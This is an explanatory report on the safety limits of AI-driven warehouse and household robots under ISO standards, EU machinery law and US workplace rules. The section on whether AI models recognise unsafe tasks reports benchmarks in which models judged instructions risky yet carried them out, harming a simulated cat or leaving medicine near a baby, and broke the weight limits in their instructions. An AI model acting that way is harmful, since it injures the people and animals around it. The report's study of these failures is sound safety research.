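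In Behrens and Pliske's impact tests on the breastbone with a small, semi-sharp probe, three quarters of the pain thresholds were at or below about 89 N/cm². If the integrator used that figure as p, pressure would be the tighter limit for any contact smaller than about 3 cm². For a 1 cm² contact, the allowed force would be 89 N instead of 280 N, and the warehouse robot's speed limit with a 5 kg load would drop from 0.54 to about 0.17 m/s. ISO's pressure limits are less strict. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) used them for a chest impact with a contact area of at least 1 cm² and arrived at 0.42 m/s for a different robot.

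Zanella and colleagues observe that doubling the contact area doubles the allowed speed, and they see this as a way to make robots more productive. Increasing the area helps only until the force limit determines the allowed speed. Padding a gripper's corners may help a lot, but extra padding on a surface that is already broad and flat will not raise the force limit.

The method does not cover sharp objects. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 deals only with blunt contact and that sharp contact should be avoided in all cases, so no speed in the table would justify handing someone an open knife. The integrator would have to change the job, for example by having the robot hold the blade inside a closed gripper, or leave the knife on a tray and back away. The same applies to a screwdriver, so "pass tools to people" is too broad a task for anyone to validate. An integrator could validate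 passing a rubber mallet, or tools in a padded holder.

### Keeping a protective distance

The integrator can also set the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. ISO calls this speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops when that distance becomes too short. The minimum distance is a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

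In an invented example, the warehouse robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed that machine-safety standards commonly use, covers 0.64 m. The robot moves 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.20 m for the last two terms brings the distance to about 1.1 m. A 15 kg load that lengthened the braking time to 0.5 seconds would increase the distance to about 1.5 m. An integrator whose sensors cannot locate the arms would have to measure from the edge of their reach, which adds as much as 1.2 m.

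This method lets the robot work quickly when nobody is near, and it makes the sharpness of the load less important. But it needs space that a narrow aisle may not have, and it rules out handing anything over while the arm is moving. Some researchers combine the two methods. In *Safe physical HRI*, the robot slows to its contact limit when a person comes within 0.73 m, and the calculated stopping distance from that speed is 0.60 m. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) also supports switching between them, because contact limits alone slow the robot even when people are far away.

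A sensible integrator might keep people at a distance while the warehouse robot carries 15 kg boxes, and use contact limits only when it hands over blunt tools at one bench. Both rules depend on knowing which task the robot is doing.

### Are the contact limits right?

Engineers have criticised the contact limits as ambiguous, too strict and too lax. They find the limits ambiguous when a person is trapped but the robot touches them only briefly, for example because it detects the contact and backs away. ISO/TS 15066 defines sustained contact in one place by whether the person can recoil, but elsewhere it also refers to how long the force lasts. Kirschner and colleagues found several defensible readings. If the warehouse robot carries a 5 kg load and the person's hand is trapped, the brief-contact force limit gives a speed of 1.35 m/s using the hand's ordinary mass, but 0.26 m/s using an infinite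 mass. Two competent integrators could therefore approve speeds that differ by a factor of about five.

They also had trouble finding M. Only one of the four commercial robots they examined had reliable manufacturer's data on the masses of its joints. An integrator without this data has to estimate M or measure the contact forces directly.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the speed limit "severely conservative". They say that the rule for m_R often overestimates the robot's mass, and that it is unrealistic to assume a collision with no rebound. The objection about rebound is weaker, because Zanella and colleagues show that the formula does not depend on what happens after maximum compression. Zanella's group partly agrees with the objection about mass. In their calculations for one lightweight arm,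 the ISO rule cut the average speed allowed against the chest by 43%. But in some positions the real effective mass was higher than the rule's figure, so the rule can also be unsafe.

Not knowing whom or what the robot might hit reduces its speed the most. If a robot cannot detect which part of the body is at risk, the integrator has to plan for contact with the face. For the same light arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate worst-case limits of about 0.15 m/s for brief contact and 0.10 m/s where someone could be trapped. *A General Safety Framework* reads the final draft of ISO 10218-2 as treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. *Safe physical HRI* takes a stricter view, reading ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot to touch the head at all.

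Tests on volunteers suggest that the limits are too lax. When Behrens and Pliske pressed a blunt probe slowly against the breastbone, three quarters of the pain thresholds were at or below 90 N, and the highest was 158 N. Sustained contact at ISO's chest limit of 140 N would therefore hurt most people at least slightly. Doubling the limits for brief contact also looks crude. In their tests with the semi-sharp probe, the pain threshold for a brief impact was about 1.4 times the threshold for sustained pressure at the breastbone, but about 3.6 times at one finger joint.

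ISO's defenders can answer that slight pain is not injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han et al., 2022) also found that volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO limits, but reached the most pain they would bear only above them. Even at that level, only a few had minor bruises. The present limits therefore seem to protect healthy adults from most injuries, but not from all pain. We can infer little from either group of results about frail people or children, whom ISO's industrial standard does not cover anyway. DGUV expects the standards committees to take the newer measurements into account in the next revision.

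Another reply is that nobody should rely on the formula alone. IFA says that integrators must measure contact forces with suitable devices to show that an application stays within the limits. Measurement settles many arguments about mass and stiffness, but it takes time for each application. That is reasonable for a welding cell that will run for years, and much less so for a robot that gets a new task every hour.

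### Who is the integrator of a robot that takes spoken tasks?

Agility Robotics' engineers do the integrator's work when they map a warehouse and configure Digit's tasks. The company in the warehouse example unpacks the robot, switches it on and tells it what to do, without a visit from engineers.

ISO 10218-2 applies to companies that buy equipment and put it together themselves, because its requirements relate to the integration, "not to a specific entity". Nelson Shea warns that many of these companies assume it does not apply to them. The principle works well when somebody visibly assembles a cell, but it is less helpful when the only new step is a spoken instruction. Since ISO counts the workpieces, the task program and the intended tasks as part of the application, an instruction such as "bring the toolbox to Anna" could create a new application that nobody has assessed.

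The manufacturer is the most natural integrator for the tasks it has declared. It sells and signs for the warehouse robot as complete machinery, and it knows the masses, braking times and safety functions that outsiders struggle to find out. It cannot validate every instruction the robot might be given, but it can validate a set of conditions, such as blunt objects of up to 5 kg handled below a certain speed. Without facts about the building that only the customer has, though, it would have to assume the worst about every site, including that a hand could be trapped. That would limit the robot to 0.13 m/s, and few customers would buy one that slow.

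The company operating the site has those facts. It chose the racking and decides who walks where, and ISO says that users can also take on any of the other roles. If the company wants the robot to carry 15 kg or pass tools, contrary to the instructions, it has the best claim to be the integrator of that new application, because nobody else has considered it. But a warehouse company probably does not own a device for measuring contact forces, and it may never learn the robot's moving mass. The worker who gives the order cannot sensibly take on the role either, because they have no way to validate a task before the robot starts it. The company could instead approve a list of tasks in advance, with help from the manufacturer or a hired integrator, and have the robot refuse the rest. That would bring back the engineer's visit and remove much of the flexibility the company paid for.

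The AI model's supplier might be a third candidate for the role of integrator. The model turns an instruction into movements, so its supplier does something close to what a programmer does for a welding cell. But the programmer knows which robot, tool and building the program is for, while a company that supplies one model for many kinds of robot does not, and it cannot calculate a safe contact speed without the robot's mass and load. The supplier has a stronger claim if it sells a particular skill for a particular robot, such as handing over mallets, because it can then test the skill and the robot together.

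It could also easily happen that nobody does the integrator's work. The manufacturer may have validated 5 kg boxes, the software supplier may have tested whether its model understands instructions, and the company may have assumed that a finished product needed no further checks. Even if all three did their own part properly, nobody would have measured what happens when a 15 kg box pins someone against the racking.

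Dividing the role is probably the most workable answer. The manufacturer would validate the conditions under which the robot accepts any task, and the site operator would supply the facts about the site and arrange an assessment before using the robot outside those conditions. A software supplier would be responsible for the skills it sells for a named robot. ISO 10218-2 allows this division but does not require it, so the parties would have to agree on it before the robot starts work. The division would also depend on the robot detecting when a request falls outside the validated conditions, including when a box is too heavy or a tool too sharp.

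## How the robot's control system holds it to the limits

The operating limits a control system can hold depend largely on what its sensors can measure. A sensor in the warehouse robot's wrist can weigh a box, so engineers can enforce a load limit with a fairly simple controller that they can test thoroughly. The same is true of limits on speed and space. No sensor can measure whether the manufacturer declared a task, so a limit on tasks depends on recognising objects, people and situations, which usually takes an AI model. Under EU law, the control system is expected to hold both kinds of limit.

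### The rules for control systems in Annex III

The European Union sets out the main rules in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. A hardware fault, an error in the control logic or a foreseeable human mistake must not lead to a hazardous situation. The system must also withstand normal operating stresses and outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. The rule on logic errors matters for AI because it applies to every machine. If a robot's AI model classifies a hand as a box handle, that is probably an error in the logic, even if the manufacturer argues that the robot is not "self-evolving" because the model stops learning before the sale.

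Under another rule, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. For example, if the manufacturer assessed the warehouse robot's braking at speeds up to 1 m/s, a technician may lower the top speed to 0.5 m/s but not raise it to 2 m/s. Similarly, the robot must not shorten its protective distance, even if it learns that it can finish sooner by passing closer to people. The section later repeats the rule as a duty to prevent such changes, so the manufacturer has to block them in the control system.

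Three more rules apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", it must be able to record certain safety decisions, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Roboticists use "task space" for the coordinates in which a gripper moves, so a manufacturer could argue that the first rule limits only where the robot goes. The more natural reading is that it limits both what the robot does and where it moves, since "movement space" would have been enough if the lawmakers had meant only geometry.

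Under this section, the robot also must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, which matters if the AI model runs on a remote server. Stopping is harder for a robot on two legs than for one on wheels, because Annex III normally requires the machine to cut power to its motors after a stop, and a humanoid without power may fall on someone. The Annex does allow an "operational stop" with the power on, if the control system monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

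### What the robot has to record

Annex III requires the control system of any machine to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and to keep that log for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, the control system must also record data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and keep that data for one year. Both logs are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These clauses therefore give an injured worker no right to see the data, though the worker may be able to obtain it under liability law.

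Section 1.1.9 also requires the robot to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information easily accessible at all times. The robot must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any modification of the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. The section does not specify how long this evidence must be kept.

These duties could leave no record of the event that matters most after an accident. If a technician changes the payload setting from 5 kg to 15 kg, the robot should have evidence of the change. But a spoken order to carry a 15 kg box changes neither the software nor the configuration, so section 1.1.9 probably does not require a record of it. The one-year log covers only safety systems, so if the AI model is not part of one, the manufacturer need not record why the robot picked up a knife.

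The July 2026 amendment may narrow this gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, lists Article 19 of the AI Act, on automatically generated logs, among the rules that the Commission must add to Annex III. But those rules apply to high-risk AI, which EUROGIP describes, in the case of machinery, as AI that performs a safety function. They might still not cover a model that only proposes tasks.

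### An AI model above a safety controller

AI-driven robots usually have two layers of control. AI models in the upper layer turn the instruction into proposed movements. A separate safety-rated controller in the lower layer enforces limits on speed, force and space, whatever the models output.

Google DeepMind's upper layer contains two models. A reasoning model plans the steps of a task and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and words into motor commands (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Developers can connect the reasoning model to any VLA, according to Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, so the two models in one robot may come from different companies.

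Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to take a box to Anna at the packing bench. A two-layer system might handle the command like this:

1. The reasoning model identifies the box and Anna, and plans to drive to the rack, grip the box, drive to the bench and put the box down.
2. The robot states the task before it starts. Where one control can trigger several different actions, Annex III requires the machine to display the chosen action clearly and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. A microphone that accepts any order seems to be such a control.
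3. The VLA looks at the camera images and sends movement commands many times a second. One of them would swing the arm at 1.4 m/s.
4. The safety controller compares the arm's measured speed with the 1 m/s limit and slows or stops it.
5. A colleague steps into the robot's path. A scanner reports someone within the protective distance, and the safety controller stops the robot without consulting the AI models.
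6. The colleague leaves. Annex III allows an automatic restart only if it creates no hazard.

The AI models can also stop the robot to keep people safe. Hansen and Xu found that the Gemini reasoning model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in an earlier model "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Manufacturers can use such a feature as an extra precaution but should not rely on it when deciding how close people may come to the robot.

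Timing is one reason for the separate controller. Hansen and Xu report that when the reasoning model was tested on finding the moment of an event in a video, its average error was 0.96 seconds. The test did not measure stopping delay, but if a stop came that late, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would be about 2.5 metres closer together.

### How reliable each safety function must be

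Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five levels, from a to e. Each level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone. The rate must be below one per 10,000 hours at level a, one per million hours at level d and one per ten million hours at level e. To find the level a function needs, the designer considers how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it.

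A robot that works 4,000 hours a year and only just meets level d would have a dangerous failure of that function about once every 250 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have about four a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury can happen only if someone needs the protection at that time.

The system's structure matters as well as its failure rate. In a "category 3" structure, no single fault disables the safety function. For example, two channels measure a joint's speed separately, and the robot stops if they disagree.

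The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d with a category 3 structure for nearly all the safety-related parts of a robot's control system, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition instead sets requirements for each safety function, and these are generally lower for the weaker Class I robots. Manufacturers can now focus on the functions whose failure would do the most harm, and buyers can ask how reliable a particular function is, such as speed monitoring, rather than asking about the robot as a whole. None of the functions in the standard can detect that a task is unsuitable.

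### What a safety controller cannot hold

The safety controller enforces what it can measure, and many operating limits concern something else.

| Operating limit | What the controller can measure | What it cannot determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and force | Joint speeds, contact force | Whether the object in the gripper is sharp |
| Load | Weight in the gripper | What the object is |
| Space | Position of the arms and base | Whether the room is still closed to the public |
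| People nearby | Distance to a person | Whether the person is a trained adult or a child |
| Task | Nothing directly | Whether a movement belongs to a declared task |

If the worker asks for a 15 kg box, the controller can stop the lift, provided that the manufacturer made load monitoring a safety function. But it would not stop the robot from bringing Anna a knife, because it cannot detect the blade and everything it measures is within limits. The knife weighs much less than 5 kg, the route is permitted, and the arm moves slowly enough that contact with a blunt box would be safe.

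Caps on speed and force cannot prevent every injury, because some dangerous tasks involve no dangerous movement. If a household robot gently puts a closed medicine bottle where a toddler can reach it, the toddler may be poisoned an hour later, when the robot is in another room.

### Whether AI models recognise unsafe tasks

Only the upper layer can catch such requests, and researchers have been testing how well it does. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, agreed with human judgements 83.6% of the time across the benchmark. On the injury questions, its score depended on the written rules in its instructions. It scored 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 94.7% with the best of the machine-generated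 "constitutions". *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind also trained its robot reasoning model on questions of this kind, so the high scores of that model may partly reflect the training.

The second, harder version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tested the leading models of September 2025 with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. The three best models named the likely type of injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. Top models correctly judged whether a proposed action would make things safer or more dangerous only 74% of the time. Two of the three scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in video than in text.

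The images came closest to testing operating limits. Under the instructions in one example, each arm could carry 10 kg, objects between 10 and 20 kg needed both arms, and the robot could not lift anything heavier. The user then asked the model to point to the items it could handle. Depending on the model, the answers broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues reduced the error rate with extra training, and letting models reason for longer also helped. Their results suggest that a weight limit written into an AI model's instructions is a weak substitute for a weight sensor.

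Models also find it easier to judge a risk than to act on that judgement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the most cautious agent in one early benchmark rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. In *IS-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o completed 81.3% of household tasks but only 33.8% safely. These results are for old models, but newer ones show the same gap.

The most detailed recent test, *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), put twelve general AI models in control of a simulated arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the instruction was to close a microwave while a cat was in the way of the door. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra said this was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but closed the door and hit the cat. The table shows six of the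 twelve models. In the remaining episodes, the model failed at the task without causing harm.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky when asked | Refused for safety when in control | Caused harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
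| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

Across all twelve models, 37.4% of the episodes ended in harm. The rate was 49.7% when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the image showed the danger, compared with 25.2% when the words alone revealed it. The models did worst on poisoning tasks, such as leaving medicine within a baby's reach. They refused only 6.7% of these tasks and caused harm in 61.1%. A safety controller helps least in such cases. Although it might have softened the blow to the cat, putting down the medicine would not have triggered it.

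In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, noticed a danger in about two thirds of its harmful episodes and tried to work around it, for example by keeping the arm away from a baby while putting medicine next to the baby. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm across the twelve models fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. If one sentence in the instructions makes that much difference, a robot maker should probably prevent operators from changing those instructions.

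Models that output only movements hardly ever refused, and their low harm rates mostly reflected incompetence. When the researchers trained one of them on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. To distinguish caution from inability, *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that need identical movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows that a robot can also be dangerous while completing its task, for example by briefly hitting something too hard or pushing a nearby object out of place. A force limit in the lower layer could catch the hard impact, but perhaps not the displaced object.

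Results on physical robots are similar. In the RoboHarm benchmark of September 2026, researchers had three AI systems control two-armed robots and gave them five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.

These tests may understate how safe a finished product would be. Chang and colleagues chose scenes in which the only safe response was to do nothing, their instructions to the models did not mention safety, and their simulator checked for dangerous situations rather than injuries. A manufacturer would normally tell the model what the robot is for and add a safety controller.

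Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when it is unsure, as Parada explains. Google DeepMind has since released a newer vision-language-action (VLA) model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in both safety and dexterity. But a high score on a general test such as ASIMOV-Agentic would not settle what a particular robot may do in a particular building, as *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out.

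### Should AI carry a safety function?

One view is that AI should never carry a safety function. Popular AI calls a model's refusals "a weak physical safety boundary" and wants limits in the machine itself. The test results support this. Suppose the warehouse robot gets one dangerous request in every 1,000 hours. With Gemini 4 Argon's harm rate of 23.8%, it would do something dangerous about once in 4,200 hours, which is worse than even performance level a allows. To match level d, it would have to carry out fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. The comparison is rough, because performance levels were not designed to measure judgement and the benchmark's scenes are not typical requests. Still, better instructions alone are unlikely to cut the harm rate by a factor of more than 200.

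AI errors are also harder to contain than hardware faults. A worn sensor usually fails in one robot at a time, and a second sensor can reveal the fault. If an AI model mistakes a certain kind of knife for a ruler, every robot with that model may make the same mistake at once, and checking the model against a second copy would not reveal the error.

The opposing view is that only AI can enforce a limit on tasks. If the rule about the "defined task" covers what the robot does as well as where it moves, some part of the control system has to recognise when a request goes beyond the task, and a speed monitor cannot. Keeping AI out of the safety functions would leave the risk from the knife in place, perhaps with only the manual to address it, which is the last resort under Annex III. The lawmakers evidently expected some AI to be used for safety, because they listed machine-learning systems that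 ensure safety functions among the products that need an outside certifier.

Robot makers can partly avoid the choice by letting the AI model tighten limits but never loosen them. They would design the lower layer for the most dangerous object the robot could hold. The warehouse robot, for example, would keep its protective distance from people whenever its gripper was closed. The model could still refuse to fetch a knife, but if it failed to recognise one, the lower layer would stop the robot before it reached Anna.

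A robot that must always keep a protective distance from people can never pass anyone a tool. If the manufacturer lets the AI model override that distance when it recognises a rubber mallet, a recognition error can injure someone, so the recognition is a safety function even if the manufacturer doesn't call it one. A simpler solution would be to put approved tools in padded holders with electronic tags and have a safety-rated tag reader permit the handover. This turns a limit on tasks into one a sensor can check, but it works only for tools approved and tagged in advance.

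A ban on using AI for safety functions therefore looks workable in a closed warehouse with a short list of jobs. It is much harder to sustain in a home, where nobody will tag every object and where keeping the robot away from people doesn't protect them from medicine it has left on a low table. Current models are not reliable enough to be the only protection there either, so for now a manufacturer would have to physically prevent the robot from doing many household tasks, for example by giving it a gripper that cannot pick up small bottles.

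## What the site operator may change

No sensor can check whether a job suits a particular room and the people in it, so somebody at the site has to decide. The site operator chooses the robot's tasks and, if it employs people, must protect them while the robot works. A household normally has only the first of these roles. Even if a family employs a cleaner, EU law on safety at work does not bind it, because that law does not count domestic servants as workers.

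The company in the warehouse example has both roles, and they can conflict. The manager who wants the 15 kg boxes moved by Friday may also have to decide whether the robot can move them safely.

### What an employer has to do

*Directive 2009/104/EC* is the main EU law on using machines at work. Member states implement it through their own laws, which may be stricter. Employers must provide equipment that is suitable for the work "or properly adapted for that purpose". They must consider the hazards already present in the workplace and those the equipment adds, and minimise any risk they cannot remove.

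A CE marking helps with only part of the employer's duties. It indicates that a machine complies with product law. The employer must use compliant machines and keep them compliant throughout their working life. But the manufacturer assessed the warehouse robot for closed warehouses in general, not for one with a steep ramp and a blind corner beside the canteen.

The duty to assess local risks comes from the EU's general workplace safety law, the Framework Directive (89/391/EEC), which applies in full to work equipment. Employers must evaluate the risks to their workers, including risks from their choice of equipment, and adjust their precautions as circumstances change.

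If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before its first use and again after assembly at a new site. The employer must also have the machine inspected after exceptional events that could make it unsafe, such as an accident, a modification or a long period out of use, and must keep the results.

If a machine poses a specific risk, only people the employer has assigned to use it may do so. The employer must train them and give them information they can understand about the conditions of use and foreseeable abnormal situations. The employer must also warn people who work nearby, even if they never use the robot.

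For mobile equipment, the Directive requires traffic rules and measures that keep workers on foot out of the area where self-propelled machines operate. Lawmakers probably had forklift trucks in mind. If the work cannot be done properly without people there, the employer must take steps to prevent the machine from injuring them. An employer that wants a robot to work among its staff has to rely on this exception, and should be able to explain why the job needs people there.

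### What national governments can add

Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets member states make their own rules on installing and using machinery. The article covers "persons, including workers", so these rules can protect customers and visitors too. A government might require a licence for anyone who assigns tasks to a general-purpose robot, or ban such robots from nurseries during opening hours.

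These rules must not allow modifications that conflict with the Regulation, so a government could not, for example, let warehouses disable a robot's scanner on night shifts. Under Article 4, a government also cannot obstruct the sale or first use of a compliant machine for reasons the Regulation already covers.

A rule about use can be hard to separate from a rule about the product. Suppose a member state limits robots in shops to 0.3 m/s. If a robot has a speed setting that the shop can adjust, this is a rule about use. If it has no such setting, the shop has to alter the robot or stop using it. The manufacturer could then reasonably complain that the state is obstructing a lawful product, and the text of the Regulation does not clearly settle whether that complaint would succeed.

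### Can an employer go beyond the manufacturer's limits?

As a rule of thumb, an employer may narrow the manufacturer's limits but not widen them. Narrowing is usually straightforward. The employer can restrict the warehouse robot to 3 kg boxes, to two aisles or to the night shift, and may have to on an unusually hazardous site. But tightening one limit can create a risk elsewhere. If the employer confines the robot to a narrow aisle to keep it away from the packing benches, anyone it meets there is more likely to be trapped against the racking, so the safe contact speed is lower.

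The rule is less accurate about widening the limits. The work equipment directive requires equipment to be appropriate for the operation and the conditions. It does not expressly prohibit uses outside the manufacturer's instructions, and it refers to those instructions only in connection with erecting and dismantling equipment. Suppose the manual mentions only boxes, and the company wants to move 3 kg sacks of packing foam. It could probably show that the robot is suitable by checking that the gripper holds the sacks reliably and that they do not block the sensors.

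The Directive directly addresses one use of equipment beyond its design. In exceptional cases, employers may lift people with equipment not specifically designed for it, if they take appropriate safety measures in line with national law or practice that provides for supervision. This could mean that lawmakers accepted some uses beyond a machine's design, or that they thought such uses needed express permission. The stricter reading makes sense for something as dangerous as lifting people, but it would be odd to require express permission for a load such as sacks of foam.

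Carrying 15 kg is much harder to justify. Under Annex III, a powered lifting machine must generally withstand a static test at 1.25 times its maximum working load and a dynamic test at 1.1 times that load. If these rules apply to the warehouse robot and its maximum working load is 5 kg, its manufacturer has to show that it can hold 6.25 kg and work with 5.5 kg. Neither test is evidence that it can carry 15 kg. The company itself would have to establish the robot's strength, stability, braking distance and contact forces, probably without the manufacturer's data. If it also altered the robot to get past a load limit, it might legally become the manufacturer.

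An employer's legal position may also affect the manufacturer's. According to the Regulation's preamble, a machine should count as non-compliant only under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse omits the word "lawful", and a preamble cannot override the articles and annexes. Still, a manufacturer could argue that it need not design for a use that workplace law forbids. The argument would be stronger if national law clearly banned the use than if an employer had merely assessed the use badly.

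An employer may narrow a robot's operating limits after checking for side effects. It may go beyond the instructions only if it can show that the robot is suitable for the new use with its protective functions intact. An employer without engineers or the manufacturer's data often cannot show this, so in practice it cannot go beyond the instructions.

### What a remote supervisor can order

The warehouse robot counts as "autonomous mobile machinery" under Annex III because it can perform its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, Annex III requires such a machine to have a supervisory function, which lets a person check on it remotely from time to time and give it limited orders.

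While the supervisory function is active, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and position, and alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. The robot must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

The European Union allows only a few orders through this function.

| What the remote person wants to do | Does the supervisory function allow it? |
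| --- | --- |
| Stop or start the robot | Yes |
| Move it to a safe position and a safe state | Yes |
| Raise its speed limit or override a scanner | No |
| Give it a new task | Probably not, unless "start" includes choosing what to start |
| Steer it continuously with a joystick | No. The person is then a "driver", and the rules for remote-controlled machinery apply |

The function may accept the permitted orders only when the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the area where the robot moves and works, directly or through cameras. Read literally, this rule would block a remote stop if a camera failed, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. A sensible manufacturer would make the robot stop by itself when the supervisor loses the view. The control system has to perform the safety functions by itself even while a supervisor is giving orders.

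Stopping is not always safe either. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping partway through an action can create new risks, and recommends testing for this by choosing random points to withdraw the robot's permission to act. If the warehouse robot stops with a box halfway onto a shelf, the box may fall. A humanoid may itself fall, and according to Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, the companies that deploy humanoids currently bear the risk of the resulting injuries and damage. An order to move to a safe position may be more useful than an order to stop.

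A supervisor is also poor protection against an unsuitable task. The supervisor may not be watching when the robot picks up a knife, and the rules require an alert only if the system recognises the situation as dangerous or unforeseen. The rules also don't limit how many robots one person may supervise, so the employer has to decide how many a supervisor can realistically watch.

Supervisors may get wider powers over some high-risk AI systems when the European Union adds the AI Act's relevant requirements to Annex III. Those requirements include human oversight, which can involve overriding a system's output as well as stopping the system.

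### Employers in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the CE marking for industrial robots. Federal law does not require robot makers to assess their products against a list like Annex III and declare that they comply before selling them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers instead. Under the "general duty clause" of federal safety law, an employer must keep its workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm to its employees. OSHA also has general machine-guarding rules.

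Federal OSHA has no general requirement for a comprehensive written risk assessment, as Occupational Health & Safety's *What U.S. Safety Managers Can Learn From Europe’s Written Risk Assessment Rule* (2026) explains. An American warehouse operator could therefore give a robot a new task without documenting why it thought the task was safe. The operator could still breach the general duty clause if the task involved a serious hazard that the industry recognised and the operator could feasibly have reduced. This gives American employers more freedom to set a robot's limits, but less certainty that an inspector will later accept them.

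Voluntary standards provide much of the detail. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, have published a new edition of the national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Its first two parts adopt ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report. US experts wrote the third part, with Canadian input, because ISO does not cover users' duties in detail.

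Part 3 covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices at companies that use robot cells. Robotics and Automation News (2026) explains that risks often come from how people use, reconfigure or maintain a robot over time, rather than from the robot itself. ANSI describes the part as guidance for users. An employer can legally ignore it, but it has some indirect legal force because OSHA may use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

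The warehouse robot is mobile, so ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, a newer standard for industrial mobile robots, is a closer match. It covers users' responsibilities in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

Federal researchers are still collecting information about humanoid robots. In November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health asked the public eight questions, including which hazards to workers matter most, but proposed no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026).

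### Lowering the warehouse robot's speed

The company can halve the robot's top speed from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s without anyone's permission if it uses a setting that the manufacturer provides, and the manufacturer does not have to reassess anything. The company should still update its own workplace assessment, because a slower robot spends longer in each aisle and staff may try to squeeze past it.

The company could make a mistake by using the lower speed to justify relaxing another limit, such as the protective distance. With the same reaction time and braking strength, the robot now needs about 0.25 seconds to stop instead of 0.4, and the protective distance calculated earlier falls from about 1.1 m to about 0.7 m. The controller may shorten the distance automatically if the manufacturer designed it to do so and assessed that function. Otherwise, the company should not change the distance.

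Contact can still be unsafe in some places at the lower speed. That speed is just below the 0.54 m/s limit for a worker's chest when the robot carries a 5 kg box and the worker can move away, but it is more than twice the limit for a worker trapped against the racking.

### Letting visitors into the warehouse

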